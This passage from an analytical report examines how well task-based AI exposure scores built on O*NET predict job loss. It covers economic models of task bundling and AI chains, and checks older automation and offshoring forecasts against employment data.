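O*NET publishes one profile for each occupation, without separate figures for industries or kinds of employer. Its estimates are meant to distinguish between occupations and, according to its documentation, are "not necessarily designed to capture all of the subtle differences between jobs".

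The economists David Autor and Michael Handel asked a representative sample of American workers about their own tasks, and reported in 2013 that tasks varied substantially within occupations and helped to predict which workers earned more. In a hypothetical occupation, half of the workers do tasks A to E and the other half do tasks F to J. The occupation's profile lists all ten tasks, each relevant to 50 per cent of the workers, although no worker does all ten. If AI can speed up only A to E, the occupation scores 0.5 for exposure, although half of the workers are fully exposed and the rest not at all.

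The survey's quality checks could make this worse. In 2010 the checks flagged respondents as possible outliers if they rated fewer than half of the listed tasks as relevant and few of them as important. Such a respondent may have filled in the form carelessly, or may work for an employer that has already moved most of the old tasks elsewhere. The National Research Council's panel noted more generally that when workers in one occupation give different ratings, they may be describing jobs that really differ.

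Applying American task lists to other countries also means assuming that employers there divide up work in the same way. Petrol stations are a counterexample, because where self-service is banned, attendants do work that drivers do elsewhere.

### Raters who disagree about the same task

In 2023, human annotators and GPT-4 chose the same exposure label for 66 per cent of tasks. Agreement between raters was no better when Yin and colleagues applied the same rubric with three newer AI models, and it fell as low as 57 per cent.

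The range of 14 to 51 per cent that Yin reported for IZA World of Labor is probably the share of the average job's tasks that AI could affect, though Yin described it as the share of occupations with high direct exposure. *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, from Northwestern University, where Yin works, describes it as a share of tasks, and the range matches the 3.6-fold gap in average exposure between models. The share of occupations at high risk varied more, from 3 to 51 per cent.

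Random errors in labels would largely cancel out in an average over thousands of tasks. A gap this large between averages means that some models consistently give higher exposure ratings than others, so adding more tasks will not remove the gap. It also affects employment research, where Yin and colleagues found that the estimated link between exposure and individual workers' employment varied 2.4-fold depending on which model labelled the tasks. For counties, one set of labels gave a significant fall in employment and another gave a rise too small to distinguish from zero.

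Records of how people use AI avoid the labelling problem, but one company's users are not representative of workers. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) changed only the platform that supplied the records, and the estimated change in employment after ChatGPT's release varied by a factor of 1.9. Records from the consumer and business versions of the same company's product gave estimates with opposite signs.

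Human raters would not settle what the correct scores are either. Gan asked four people to rate how far each of 200 randomly chosen tasks consists of producing something, without showing them the AI's scores. This is a different question from AI exposure, but it calls for much the same kind of judgement. The four disagreed substantially with one another. The AI's score had a correlation of 0.81 with their average, and for each of the four, it predicted the other three people's ratings better than that person did. Gan concludes that no task has a single correct value.

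### What perfect labels would still miss

Even if every O*NET entry were up to date and every label correct, the database would still rate each task separately. Most of the reorganisations described so far depended on connections between tasks or on factors outside them.

The data leave out the order in which work is done. Two clerks might each handle a document in four equal steps, two of which AI can do. If AI can do the first two steps of one clerk's work, the document changes hands once. If it can do steps one and three of the other's, the document changes hands three times. Both clerks have an exposure score of 0.5, but the second clerk's employer may find that the handoffs take more effort than AI saves.

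O*NET also leaves out hand-offs between people, because it describes each occupation separately. It could have described all 19 jobs in Mutual Benefit Life's old process correctly without showing the delays that led the company to merge those jobs.

A list of tasks also doesn't show why an employer has put them into one job, as Cabot Bank did with overdrafts and stopped cheques. That reason determines whether the employer can split the job cheaply or give part of it to somebody else.

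The survey team draws its sample by workplace, so it knows where each worker is employed, but it publishes no results by employer. A canteen cook at Daimler has the same profile as one at a catering company, who probably earns less.

O*NET's ratings of task importance describe the worker's job as it stands, so they don't show whether the work is needed. A Ford clerk could truthfully have rated matching invoices to orders as extremely important to the job while Ford's managers were working out how to do without invoices.

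O*NET's designers saw part of this gap. Their 1990s prototype included detailed measures of organisational context, but the survey was not collecting them when the National Research Council's panel reported in 2010. In a field test, only 181 of the 661 workplaces that had received questionnaires passed them on to workers, so there was strong pressure to ask for less. Meisenbacher and colleagues still found in 2025 that O*NET described organisational context in much less detail than tasks. It does ask about related matters, such as how often people talk face to face and how free they are to set their own priorities. But it reports an average for the occupation, which doesn't show whether a particular firm has reorganised.

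Lee (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI in *Predicting AI's Impact on Labor Is a Core Machine Learning Problem*. Lee argues that exposure scores are a poor guide to how firms may redesign roles and change the number of people each manager supervises. These changes can alter the demand for workers even while AI's measured abilities stay the same.

### Scoring six lost jobs in advance

The historical cases can be used to test how much these gaps matter. The table scores each job as a forecaster might have shortly before it changed, using something like the 2023 rubric to judge whether the machines then available or in prospect could halve the time for its main tasks. Nobody did this at the time, so the scores are judgements, and another rater might disagree with some of them.

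| Job and date | Likely score | What happened | Missing fact that would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump attendant, 1969 | Low: physical work | Drivers took over the pumping | The customer was on site and could do the task, where the law allowed it |
| Ford accounts payable clerk, early 1980s | High: paperwork that suited computers | Ford stopped using invoices and needed 75% fewer staff where it did so | Other departments caused most of the work, and Ford could pay without an invoice |
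| Dock worker, 1955 | Low: varied physical work | Shippers packed containers inland, and cranes lifted them aboard | Nobody had to handle the goods piece by piece at the pier |
| Inside contractor, 1900 | Low: directing a crew | Winchester replaced its contractors with salaried foremen | Who employed the crew, and on what terms |
| Telephone operator, 1917 | High: a machine could connect calls | Jobs grew until about 1930, then fell as one city after another changed to dial | The size of each town's network, and what else had to change with the switchboard |
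| Retail butcher, 1967 | Low: skilled cutting by hand | Packing plants took over much of the cutting | Another firm could cut the meat before it reached the shop |

Four of the six jobs would have looked safe. Some of their low scores would have been correct about automation, since no machine learned to do the attendant's or the contractor's work. These scores would have misled only readers who took "hard to automate" to mean "likely to last".

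The Ford clerk's high score would have correctly predicted job cuts, but most of the cuts came from removing the cause of the mismatches, not from faster computers. A forecaster who credited the software would have predicted similar cuts wherever a firm installed it, even at firms that kept their invoices.

Only the telephone operator's score matches both the outcome and its cause, and even that score would have been a poor forecast for more than a decade. The census may not have treated inside contractors as an occupation, in which case they could not be scored.

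These six cases cannot show how often exposure scores fail, because they are all jobs that shrank or disappeared, and most were chosen because reorganisation was involved. A fair test would also include jobs that scored low and lasted.

In four of the six cases, an organisation that worked in the new way already existed. A Los Angeles petrol station had offered self-service in 1947, Mazda used five people to pay its suppliers, independent telephone companies used Strowger's switches before AT&T did, and supermarket chains had begun to cut meat centrally in the early 1960s. A forecaster who compared employers would have had a warning that the task lists lacked. The warning would not have been reliable, because many unusual firms are never copied.

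### In defence of the scores

O*NET is mainly meant to help people choose careers and to help employment offices and colleges advise them. A student deciding whether to become a paralegal needs a typical profile of the job and doesn't need to know how each law firm divides its work. The omissions are a problem only when researchers use the database to predict what employers will do.

O*NET still has advantages for researchers that no alternative matches. It is free, covers nearly every occupation, and describes them all in the same terms. Private companies also analyse jobs, but according to O*NET's documentation they do so for particular employers and purposes, so their results are neither public nor comparable. O*NET's openness has also made the criticism possible, since Yin and colleagues could test the 2023 scores only because anyone could reuse the tasks and the rubric.

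The researchers who produce the scores also warn against reading them as forecasts. Mouchel and colleagues recommend that anyone who uses an index for policy report how the results change under other assumptions. Yin would keep the scores as an indicator of where AI's abilities are advancing fastest, but wants researchers to publish a range instead of a single number.

This is a good defence of the scores as a first look at where AI might be useful. A published range is less useful to a government deciding whom to retrain, because it shows how far raters disagree about what AI can do. In 1969, every rater might have agreed that the machines of the day couldn't pump petrol, and the range would have been narrow and reassuring.

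### Data that could fill the gaps

O*NET plans to raise the number of its measures of working conditions from 57 to 81 in a future release, adding measures of remote work, electronic monitoring and work design. Putka and two colleagues have also proposed 16 indices of AI's effect on occupations. HumRRO, the research organisation where two of the three work, says existing studies concentrate on tasks and pay less attention to behaviour such as collaborating and helping colleagues. The new measures and indices would improve the description of each occupation, but neither set is designed to show how work moves between occupations or firms.

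Job advertisements come from individual employers and appear continuously. Meisenbacher and colleagues used language software to match more than 155 million US advertisements to O*NET's tasks and other categories, and built monthly figures for occupations, industries and states from 2015 to 2025. If employers began to ask receptionists to do a bookkeeper's tasks, these figures could show the change long before the next O*NET survey.

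The matching is imperfect. In one of the paper's examples, the software linked an advertisement for a barista to five tasks. Serving drinks and restocking shelves are clearly correct, but the advertisement does not mention assigning duties to project personnel or determining packaging requirements. Advertisements are also written to attract applicants, and they provide little information about a firm that reorganises without hiring. Matching them to existing O*NET tasks may miss work not yet on the list.

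Process logs would come closest to recording the order of tasks and the hand-offs between workers. Many firms handle purchasing, claims or orders in software that records the time and user for each step. An analyst can use these logs to reconstruct the path of each case, how long it waited and how often it went back for correction. A log at Ford would have shown payments stalling whenever the documents disagreed. But firms seldom share their logs, and the logs leave out conversations and anything else that happens outside the software. Lee describes similar problems with data on how firms use AI, much of which is private and inconsistently recorded.

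Records of who works where can reveal outsourcing, as the German social security files did, and changes in the mix of staff. In the United States, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2025) uses monthly payroll records up to September 2025, covering millions of workers at tens of thousands of firms. Gan cites a study of the résumés of about 65 million US workers. The Census Bureau has linked its records of employers and employees to patents, according to the National Academies, which lets researchers follow inventors from firm to firm. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) goes further towards combining data on tasks with data on employers, by measuring exposure separately for different firms from 2010 to 2023.

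Employment records show a reorganisation only after it has happened, and they do not show where the tasks went. O*NET could collect some of this information by adding one question. When a worker marks a task as not part of the job, the questionnaire moves on to the next task. It could first ask who or what does the task at that workplace: a machine, a colleague, the customer, another firm or nobody. Some workers would not know, and a longer form might reduce the response rate further. But the answers would separate automation from reorganisation, task by task, in a survey that already covers nearly every occupation.

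## Economic models in which job boundaries change

An exposure score adds up an occupation's tasks as if they were independent and would always belong to the same job. The standard economic model of automation makes similar assumptions. A firm has a set of independent tasks and gives each one to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. In 2026 economists published several models that drop at least one of these assumptions.

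Most of the new models concern the cost of dividing work. Narrow jobs let people specialise, but *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) points out that somebody eventually has to combine the separate activities. AI can change both the benefit of specialising and the cost of combining.

### Tasks whose qualities multiply

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed the *O-ring theory*, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If a product is worthless unless every step goes well, its value depends on the qualities of the steps multiplied together, so one bad step reduces the value of good work on the others.

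Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply this theory to a single job. The worker has a fixed number of hours, and each task turns out better the more time it gets. A machine can take over any task at a fixed quality, and the worker then divides the freed time among the remaining tasks. Imas writes out the formulas. A worker with n tasks, h hours and productivity a produces

output = (a × h ÷ n)ⁿ

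If machines do k of the tasks at quality θ (theta), this becomes

output = θᵏ × (a × h ÷ (n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

In an invented example, a worker spends eight hours a week on each of their five tasks, which produces a quality of 1. Machines also work at quality 1.

| Tasks done by machines | Hours for each remaining task | Quality of each remaining task | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 1.25 | 2.4 |
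| 2 | 13.3 | 1.67 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 20 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 40 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | none | none | 1 |

With three tasks automated, the job has an exposure score of 0.6, and the worker's output is more than six times as high as before. Output rises because the worker now has much more time for the two remaining tasks, which are the bottleneck. Gans and Goldfarb call this the *focus* mechanism. The machines can be worse than the worker was and still raise output, as long as they reach a quality of about 0.54.

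Automating a fourth task lowers output. The machine is as good as the worker originally was, but the worker now spends 20 hours on that task and does it at a quality of 2.5. A firm with this machine would never stop at four tasks, because it would do better automating three, or possibly all five, which would leave no wage to pay. This is why Gans and Goldfarb expect firms to automate in jumps even if machines improve smoothly. A reader who commented on Imas's essay concluded that office workers' value could keep rising until the firm can automate the last few tasks, and then vanish overnight.

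In Gans and Goldfarb's model, a worker's income can rise under partial automation because the remaining tasks become more valuable. They conclude that indices which add up tasks "will overstate displacement when tasks are complements", that is, when each task is worth more if the others are done well.

That conclusion depends on customers. If the firm in the example wanted only the old output, the worker could spend eight hours on each of the two remaining tasks and work 16 hours instead of 40, which is the 60 per cent saving that the score suggests. The score therefore gives the right figure for the time that machines free up, and the dispute is over how the firm uses that time. Gans's 2026 essay *The Last Ten Per Cent* describes both outcomes for lawyers whose routine work disappears. They might give clients better advice and attract more of them, or there might be less legal work and fewer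 lawyers.

Imas adds that the number of tasks in a job matters. If a firm spends $10 million to automate the last task that people do in a job, it saves the whole wage, but if 19 other tasks remain, it still needs the worker. Imas therefore thinks long-haul truck drivers, whose job consists of a few core tasks, are at greater risk than management consultants, whose work scores higher for AI exposure but combines seven or eight tasks that depend on one another. The argument is plausible, but the number of tasks is hard to measure because it depends on how finely someone divides the job, and driving, for example, could count as one task or a dozen.

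### AI chains

The tasks in the O-ring model have no order. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) instead models production as a fixed sequence of *steps*, all of which the firm must complete. These steps correspond to what O*NET calls tasks.

A person can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and check the result. AI can also do several consecutive steps, with the person checking only the final output. Demirer and colleagues call this an *AI chain*. In their example, a data scientist defines a question, fetches the data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents the findings. AI could do the middle three steps, and the data scientist would check only the report.

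AI succeeds at each step with some probability, and a failure at any step spoils the chain. The worker then repeats the attempt until the output passes. If the worker needs t minutes to prompt the AI and check the last step, and the success rates of the steps are q₁, q₂ and so on, the average time is

time for a chain = t ÷ (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

Each extra step lowers the chance of success but adds no extra check. The AI's own running time counts as free.

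In an invented example, a job has five steps that each take 60 minutes by hand, or 300 minutes in all. AI succeeds 90 per cent of the time at three of them and can't do the other two. Prompting and checking take 15 minutes.

| | The three AI steps are adjacent | The three AI steps are scattered |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps by hand | 120 minutes | 120 minutes |
| AI steps | 15 ÷ 0.9³ = 21 minutes | 3 × (15 ÷ 0.9) = 50 minutes |
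| Total | 141 minutes | 170 minutes |
| Exposure score | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The score is the same in both cases, but the firm saves 53 per cent of the worker's time in one and 43 per cent in the other. The gap depends partly on the assumption that checking the combined output of three steps takes no longer than checking the output of one. If the combined check took more than about 36 minutes, the chain would lose its advantage. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains might take longer to check, and say that chaining is still worthwhile if the extra checking takes less time than doing the added step separately.

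The other assumption is that AI is almost useless at the remaining two steps. If it succeeded at one of them more than about 20 per cent of the time, the cheapest arrangement for the scattered job would be to run an AI chain straight through that step. The worker would then check about six attempts on average, which few people would tolerate.

A chain can therefore take over steps that AI does badly. Suppose a step takes a person 20 minutes, and AI gets it right 60 per cent of the time. On its own, the step would take 15 ÷ 0.6 = 25 minutes with AI, so a person keeps it. Now put it between two steps that take 60 minutes each by hand and at which AI succeeds 90 per cent of the time:

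| Arrangement | Worker's time |
|---|---|
| AI does the outer steps with separate checks, and a person does the middle step | 16.7 + 20 + 16.7 = 53 minutes |
| A chain covers two steps, and AI does the third with a separate check | 27.8 + 16.7 = 44 minutes |
| One chain covers all three steps | 15 ÷ (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9) = 31 minutes |

AI takes the middle step because a person doing it would first have to check the AI's work on the previous step. The person would keep the step only if AI's success rate fell below about 35 per cent. Under a rubric like the one from 2023, the step would count as unexposed because AI makes it slower, but the worker would still lose it.

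In this example the chain fails about half the time, so the arrangement works only as well as the worker checks the output. The model assumes that the worker catches every failure, including a mistake made two steps earlier. But a wrong figure in the data could easily go unnoticed in a report that reads well. Undetected errors would make long chains more expensive than the formula suggests, and firms that knew this would have people do more of the steps.

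The order of steps can also determine whether a firm uses AI at all. Demirer and colleagues describe a job with four steps, two fairly easy for AI and two hard. If the easy and hard steps alternate, the firm does best without AI. If the two easy steps are next to each other, it does best to have AI do both in a chain.

Gains from better AI are uneven for the same reason. In another of the paper's examples, two steps take 14 minutes by hand. The firm starts using AI for the easier step once AI succeeds at it half the time. When AI's success rate reaches 92 per cent on the easier step and about 40 per cent on the harder one, the total has fallen only to about 10 minutes. The firm then chains both steps, and the total falls to 4 minutes as AI approaches perfection. Demirer and colleagues offer this as one explanation for the productivity J-curve.

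### Evidence on neighbouring steps

To test the model, Demirer and colleagues needed to know which tasks AI could do, which it was doing, and in what order people did them. They used the human exposure labels of 2023 to identify the tasks AI could do, and Anthropic's records of the tasks for which people use Claude to identify those it was doing. O*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so they asked GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to put each occupation's tasks in the most reasonable order.

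They also used descriptions of business processes from the American Productivity & Quality Center, whose members had listed the steps in the order people perform them. These cover 13,482 steps in 525 groups of processes, such as procurement and order management. The team labelled each step by matching it to the O*NET task with the most similar wording. The matching lost a lot of information. Only 4 per cent of the steps were labelled as using AI, compared with 13 per cent of O*NET tasks.

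In both datasets, the tasks for which people used AI occurred in longer runs than random reshuffling would produce, though the runs were still short. They averaged 1.45 tasks in the occupations and 1.16 steps in the business processes.

The team then compared similar tasks in different occupations. A task was about 11 percentage points more likely to involve AI if the task just before it did, and the same was true of the task just after. Some of this reflected differences between kinds of occupation. The effect fell to between 4 and 6 points when the team compared only occupations in the same family, or only tasks with the same underlying activity, but that is still sizeable when only 13 per cent of all tasks involve AI. In these narrower comparisons, tasks two places away made no detectable difference, which fits the short runs.

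Demirer and colleagues calculated a *fragmentation index* for whole jobs. It is the number of separate pieces of work that would remain for people if AI did every exposed step, divided by the total number of steps. Each run of consecutive AI steps counts as one piece. In the invented five-step job, the index is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6 if the AI steps are adjacent and 5 ÷ 5 = 1 if they are scattered.

Demirer and colleagues found that, at a given level of exposure, people used AI for a smaller share of the steps in more fragmented business processes. They found no clear effect of fragmentation in occupations. They think the effect appeared only in business processes because the real order of the work was recorded there. That explanation is reasonable, but the business processes also cover a narrower range of work, so the effect may not exist elsewhere.

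The largest weakness is that GPT-5-mini generated the order of the tasks. A language model might put similar tasks next to each other, and people tend to use AI for similar tasks, so neighbouring tasks would match in AI use even if nobody had chained them. Demirer and colleagues got much the same results with ten other prompts. Their method also recovered the real order to a substantial degree when they tested it on the business processes and on eight logs that software had recorded as people worked. But too few steps in the business processes were comparable to repeat the test on neighbours, so that test's result depends entirely on the generated order.

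The records of Claude use are also poor evidence of chains, because they show that people used Claude for two neighbouring tasks but not whether it passed its work from one to the other without a check. Demirer and colleagues therefore had to treat assisted and fully automated tasks alike. They describe their results as associations, not causal effects.

The evidence so far suggests that people's use of AI depends partly on how exposed tasks fit together, but it doesn't show who lost a job as a result. Lund and colleagues go further than this evidence when they write that a score which treats tasks as independent "will systematically misread which jobs are at risk".

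### Where a firm divides one job from the next

In the short run, Demirer and colleagues assume that job boundaries and pay stay fixed. In the long run, the firm can redraw the boundaries, and the cost of each job becomes

cost = total skill the job requires × (time for its tasks + time to hand over the work)

The firm pays for all of a worker's skills, even when the worker isn't using them all. A professor earns a professor's wage while wiping the board. A cleaner would be cheaper, but the lecture would have to wait while somebody fetched one. Broad jobs waste skill in this way, but they need fewer hand-offs than narrow jobs.

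The paper's example is a job with three tasks that require skill levels of 3, 1 and 2 and take 1, 2 and 2 units of time. Handing over the work takes 3 units of time after the first task and 0.5 after the second. The first column of costs in the table comes from this example. The other two columns are invented variations in which AI changes one task.

| Division of the work | Before AI | AI cuts the skill for task 1 from 3 to 1 | AI cuts the skill and time for task 3 from 2 to 0.25 |
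|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate jobs | 18.5 | **10.5** | 14.6 |
| Tasks 1 and 2 together, task 3 separate | **18** | 11 | 14.1 |
| Task 1 separate, tasks 2 and 3 together | 24 | 16 | 14.8 |
| One job | 30 | 20 | **13.8** |

Before AI, the firm combines the first two tasks into one job because handing work over between them would take a lot of an expensive worker's time. If AI makes the first task easier, a lower-paid worker can do it and hand it over, so the firm splits the job. If AI instead makes the third task quick and simple, that task no longer justifies a separate job, and one person does all the tasks.

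Demirer and colleagues say that whether AI makes jobs broader or narrower depends on how much skill and time it removes from the tasks and how much coordination remains. They didn't test this part of the model, because they thought too little time had passed for firms to reorganise.

The formula includes the time a worker spends handing over work, but not the time the work spends waiting, as insurance applications did at Mutual Benefit Life. Customers bear much of the burden of this delay, so a calculation based on wages leaves it out.

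### Weak and strong bundles

In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) also ask how costly it is to split a job. Luis Garicano's earlier model explained why cheaper information and cheaper communication have different effects on managers. In the new model, a job has two tasks. AI can help a person with one of them, or do it alone while the person does the other.

The group of tasks in a job is its *bundle*. If the firm can easily split off a task, the bundle is weak. AI does that task, the job becomes narrower, and employment falls unless customers buy much more as the price drops. If splitting off the task is expensive, the bundle is strong. AI then makes the worker better at the job, but the firm still has to pay a person for all of it. Workers with strong bundles therefore keep more of the revenue from their work than workers with weak bundles, even if AI is equally good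 at the same task in both kinds of job.

*The task is not the job*, an article in Garicano's newsletter Silicon Continent, lists unpredictable demand as one of three things that strengthen a bundle. A customer who calls about a routine fault may turn out to have a much harder problem, and a firm can't sort such calls in advance. Wu visited a Chinese customer service firm that had used its own AI model for two years. A manager there said that separating the routine tasks from the delicate ones would require constant switching between AI and people, and that the coordination would cost too much.

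Tasks also belong together if doing one makes a person better at another. A radiologist who has spoken to the patient reads the scan better than one who sees only the image. Finally, splitting tasks may make it hard to say who is responsible for a bad result. If AI drafts an audit and a person signs it, banks and regulators still want someone to hold responsible.

Garicano's clearest comparison is between accountants and bookkeeping clerks. Frey and Osborne's 2013 forecast gave accountants and auditors a 94 per cent probability of automation. The United States now has 1.6 million of them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects their number to grow by 5 per cent by 2034 and the number of bookkeeping clerks to fall by 6 per cent. Accountants interpret the law for particular clients and are legally liable for their work, while clerks mainly record transactions.

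Travel agents had both kinds of task, and customers took over the booking. Employment of travel agents is now more than 60 per cent below its peak around 2000, but those who remain do more planning for wealthier clients. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 per cent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 per cent in 2025. Some of that increase probably came from lower-paid agents leaving, which raises the average even if nobody gets a rise.

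These cases make the idea easy to understand, but Garicano chose them knowing how they had turned out. If a job counts as a strong bundle because it survived, the theory can't explain why it survived. A forecaster would need to measure in advance the cost of splitting a job. There is little good research on which bundles will last, according to a summary of a talk by Garicano, Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026).

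Technology can also change the strength of a bundle. The deposit clerk's tasks at Cabot Bank had probably stayed in one job only because paper was expensive to move, and the bank split the job once it had digital images of the cheques.

The same thing could happen to jobs that look safe from AI. According to the Markus' Academy summary, Garicano sees unbundling as the real threat to workers. If AI made coordination easy, it could take over more of a job and leave only tasks that many more people could do, which would drive down pay. This might take only better software for passing work back and forth, not a better AI model.

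### Senior jobs that absorb junior work

*Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) models a whole labour market instead of a single firm. Tasks differ in how much expertise they need, and a job's wage depends on its most expert task. Giving simple tasks to an expert uses expensive time, but anyone else who takes them on has to reconstruct what the expert already knew. Gans calls the loss of this knowledge *context loss*.

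An invented law firm illustrates how this can eliminate a junior job. A senior lawyer costs $100 an hour and a junior $40. The firm has a set of documents that takes ten hours to review. The senior lawyer already knows the case, but the junior needs three hours to learn about it first.

| | Cost if the junior does it | Cost if the senior does it |
|---|---|---|
| Review by hand | 13 hours, $520 | 10 hours, $1,000 |
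| AI reviews the documents, and a lawyer spends an hour checking | 4 hours, $160 | 1 hour, $100 |
| AI also cuts the junior's preparation to half an hour | 1.5 hours, $60 | 1 hour, $100 |

Before AI, the firm gives the review to the junior. With AI, the review is so short that explaining the case to the junior costs more than delegating would save, so the senior does it. The AI would cut the junior's time on the review by about 70 per cent, from 13 hours to 4, but the junior loses the whole task. This happens even though both lawyers can use the same tool and the junior would be cheaper per hour with it.

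Gans calls one such outcome *bundle protection*, in which the top job survives but the less expert job that used to include the automated task disappears. Something similar happened to typists, whose managers kept their own jobs and took over the typing. A forecaster who scored only the managers' jobs would have seen little risk of job losses.

The last row of the table shows the opposite effect. If AI also explained the case to the junior, the firm would give the review back. Gans finds that AI that only reduces context loss can change the boundaries between jobs without automating a task. When AI does automate a task, the effect on the job depends partly on who can use the machine. If anyone can use its output through a standard interface, the job tends to split. If operating it requires the job-holder's knowledge, a job in the middle of the expertise range can become broader.

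The model also suggests that job descriptions, including O*NET's task lists, could become inaccurate with little effect on a firm's costs. When a firm has already chosen the cheapest boundary between two jobs, moving it slightly barely changes the total cost, but it does change what each worker does. Larger changes come when the number of jobs changes or a machine has a standard interface.

In an earlier version of the paper, Gans concentrated on studies of AI and wages, which usually assume that a job contains the same tasks before and after AI. He showed that this assumption can even make a wage gain look like a loss, or the reverse, because a skill that hardly affected pay in the old job may be the most valuable in the new one. His essay gives the example of a radiologist whose hospital starts using AI to read images. The hospital could combine talking to other doctors with overseeing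 the AI in one broad job, or create a specialist for each. The radiologist's exposure score would be the same either way, but the two arrangements reward different skills.

### When the scores are too high and when they are too low

Exposure scores tend to overestimate job loss when the remaining work keeps the job in place. This applies to an accountant whose clients need one person to be responsible, and to a lawyer whose clients will pay for the time that AI frees up. Savings are also smaller when the steps AI can do are scattered through the job, though in the invented five-step job they fall only from 53 to 43 per cent.

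Philip Trammell's *Workflows and Automation* gives another reason why exposure scores can be wrong. If doing one task makes people better at another, they may keep doing some tasks that a machine could take over. Automating the first few tasks in such a group would then have little effect, and automating the rest would have much more. The score would be too high at first and could be too low later.

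Exposure scores tend to be too low when a chain of AI steps takes over a neighbouring step that AI does badly, or when a shortened task is no longer worth handing to another worker. They can also be too low for jobs with few tasks, since automating one more may be enough to end the job. An average score doesn't capture this, because two jobs with the same average may have their exposure concentrated in one task or spread across many. Hampole and colleagues have tried to measure that difference.

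The two errors can occur in the same occupation. A forecast that is too pessimistic about senior lawyers and too optimistic about junior ones might still be right about the total number of lawyers, but that total would be of little use to a new graduate looking for a job.

Workers in the same job can also fare differently even when its boundaries don't change. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, keep each occupation's set of tasks fixed and let automation change how long workers spend on each one. They grouped about 19,000 O*NET tasks into 38 kinds and used a long-running survey of Americans' careers to estimate how skilled people were at each kind. In their projections for language models, office workers who are best at processing information leave and lose pay, while those who are better with customers stay and gain. The largest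 gains go to people who enter these jobs because the automated skill is no longer required. They conclude that exposure is best read as a measure of potential for change.

All of these models start from tasks that somebody or something has to do. Demirer and colleagues say that they hold the set of steps fixed. Their method could find the cheapest way for Ford's accounts payable department to match invoices with orders, including which steps to chain and how many clerks to keep. But it could not produce Ford's solution, which was to stop asking for invoices.

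## How well exposure scores have predicted employment

Economic models suggest that exposure scores can be too high for some jobs and too low for others. Researchers can now use employment records to check the scores and two older forecasts that worked in a similar way.

### Two older forecasts

In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, working with machine learning researchers, assessed 70 occupations and judged that the computers of the day could fully automate 37 of them, including accountants, bank loan officers and couriers. From this they projected that nearly half of US jobs were susceptible to complete automation in the near future. Bessen wrote in 2016 that none of the 37 had been completely automated. He concluded that either the forecasters had misjudged the technology or substantial economic or technical obstacles had prevented full automation.

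Bessen's check came only three years after the forecast, and a firm can take much longer than that to adopt a machine that works, as AT&T did with its switchboards. The check was also strict, because even an occupation that had lost nine-tenths of its jobs would have counted against the forecast. Accountants are stronger evidence against the forecast, since official forecasters still expect their number to grow.

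The economist Alan Blinder made a similar forecast for trade. His *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?* (2007) ranked more than 800 occupations by how easily firms could move the work abroad, based on whether workers had to be in a particular place and whether quality would suffer if they worked from a distance. Blinder estimated that 22 to 29 per cent of US jobs were, or would become within a decade or two, potentially offshorable. He did not estimate how many jobs firms would actually move.

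*Overboard on Offshore Fears* (Ozimek, 2019) matched Blinder's scores with Census Bureau employment figures for 414 occupations. Over the following decade, high-scoring occupations grew neither faster nor slower than low-scoring ones. But the share of people working from home rose most in the occupations that Blinder had rated easiest to offshore.

According to Simanaitis (2019), in *Offshored?*, Ozimek was chief economist at Upwork, a website where firms hire freelancers to work remotely. Upwork paid for the check and had an interest in good news about remote work. Parts of the report rely on Upwork's own surveys, but the main test uses public data that anyone could verify. A more serious limitation is that the test could not detect whether programming and other offshorable work would have grown faster if none of it had gone abroad. *Alternative Measures of Offshorability*, which used a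 survey, likewise found that workers in offshorable jobs were not systematically more likely to lose them.

Blinder's index is a useful comparison because it directly scored one form of reorganisation, offshoring, but did not predict which jobs would grow. The technology that let firms send work to India also let employees do it from home, and the index gave no way to tell which option firms would choose.

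### Average exposure and its spread across tasks

An occupation's average exposure score doesn't show how unevenly exposure is spread across its tasks. If AI can do a few tasks completely but little of the others, workers can spend the time they save on those other tasks, so employers may have less reason to cut jobs.

Hampole and colleagues measured the average and the spread separately for each occupation in each firm. They used résumés and job advertisements from 2010 to 2023, so their evidence mostly predates ChatGPT. The team used language models to identify the employees who were implementing AI systems and the purpose of each system. They compared these purposes with the wording of O*NET tasks and assumed that a system could replace the tasks its purpose resembled.

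Firms that use AI tend to grow faster for other reasons. To allow for this, the team predicted each firm's AI use based on AI use at the firms it usually hired from. If the health insurer UnitedHealth often hires from the retailer Target, and Target employs many AI developers, some of those developers will end up at UnitedHealth regardless of its own plans.

The team reported effects per standard deviation, which is roughly an occupation's typical distance from the average. An occupation's share of its firm's employment fell by about 14 per cent when its average exposure was one standard deviation higher, and rose by about 8 per cent when the spread was one standard deviation higher. If both were higher, the share would therefore fall by only about half as much as it would from higher average exposure alone.

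The team also checked whether the tasks stopped being part of the job. When a task's exposure was one standard deviation higher, employers' demand for the related skills fell by 4.5 per cent relative to the job's other skills. This supports the assumption that AI replaced the tasks, though an employer might also stop asking for a skill because a contractor now provides it.

Firms that used AI also became more productive and hired more people, which offset most of the losses in exposed occupations. Food preparation workers had very little exposure, but their share of total employment fell because most of their employers did not use AI and grew more slowly than firms that did. AI accounted for about 14 per cent of the differences between occupations in how their employment shares changed, so a forecaster who had known these effects in advance would still have missed most of what happened.

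Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, looked for the same pattern over almost two centuries. An AI model described the tasks of US census occupations in each decade from 1850, and the team compared the descriptions with patents from the time. Occupations with high average exposure grew more slowly, and those with exposure limited to a few tasks did better. The pattern held in most periods but not between 1880 and 1920, when the census changed many of its definitions. The team could not see which firms had adopted an invention. Information about which occupations later disappeared may also have influenced the AI model's descriptions of their tasks.

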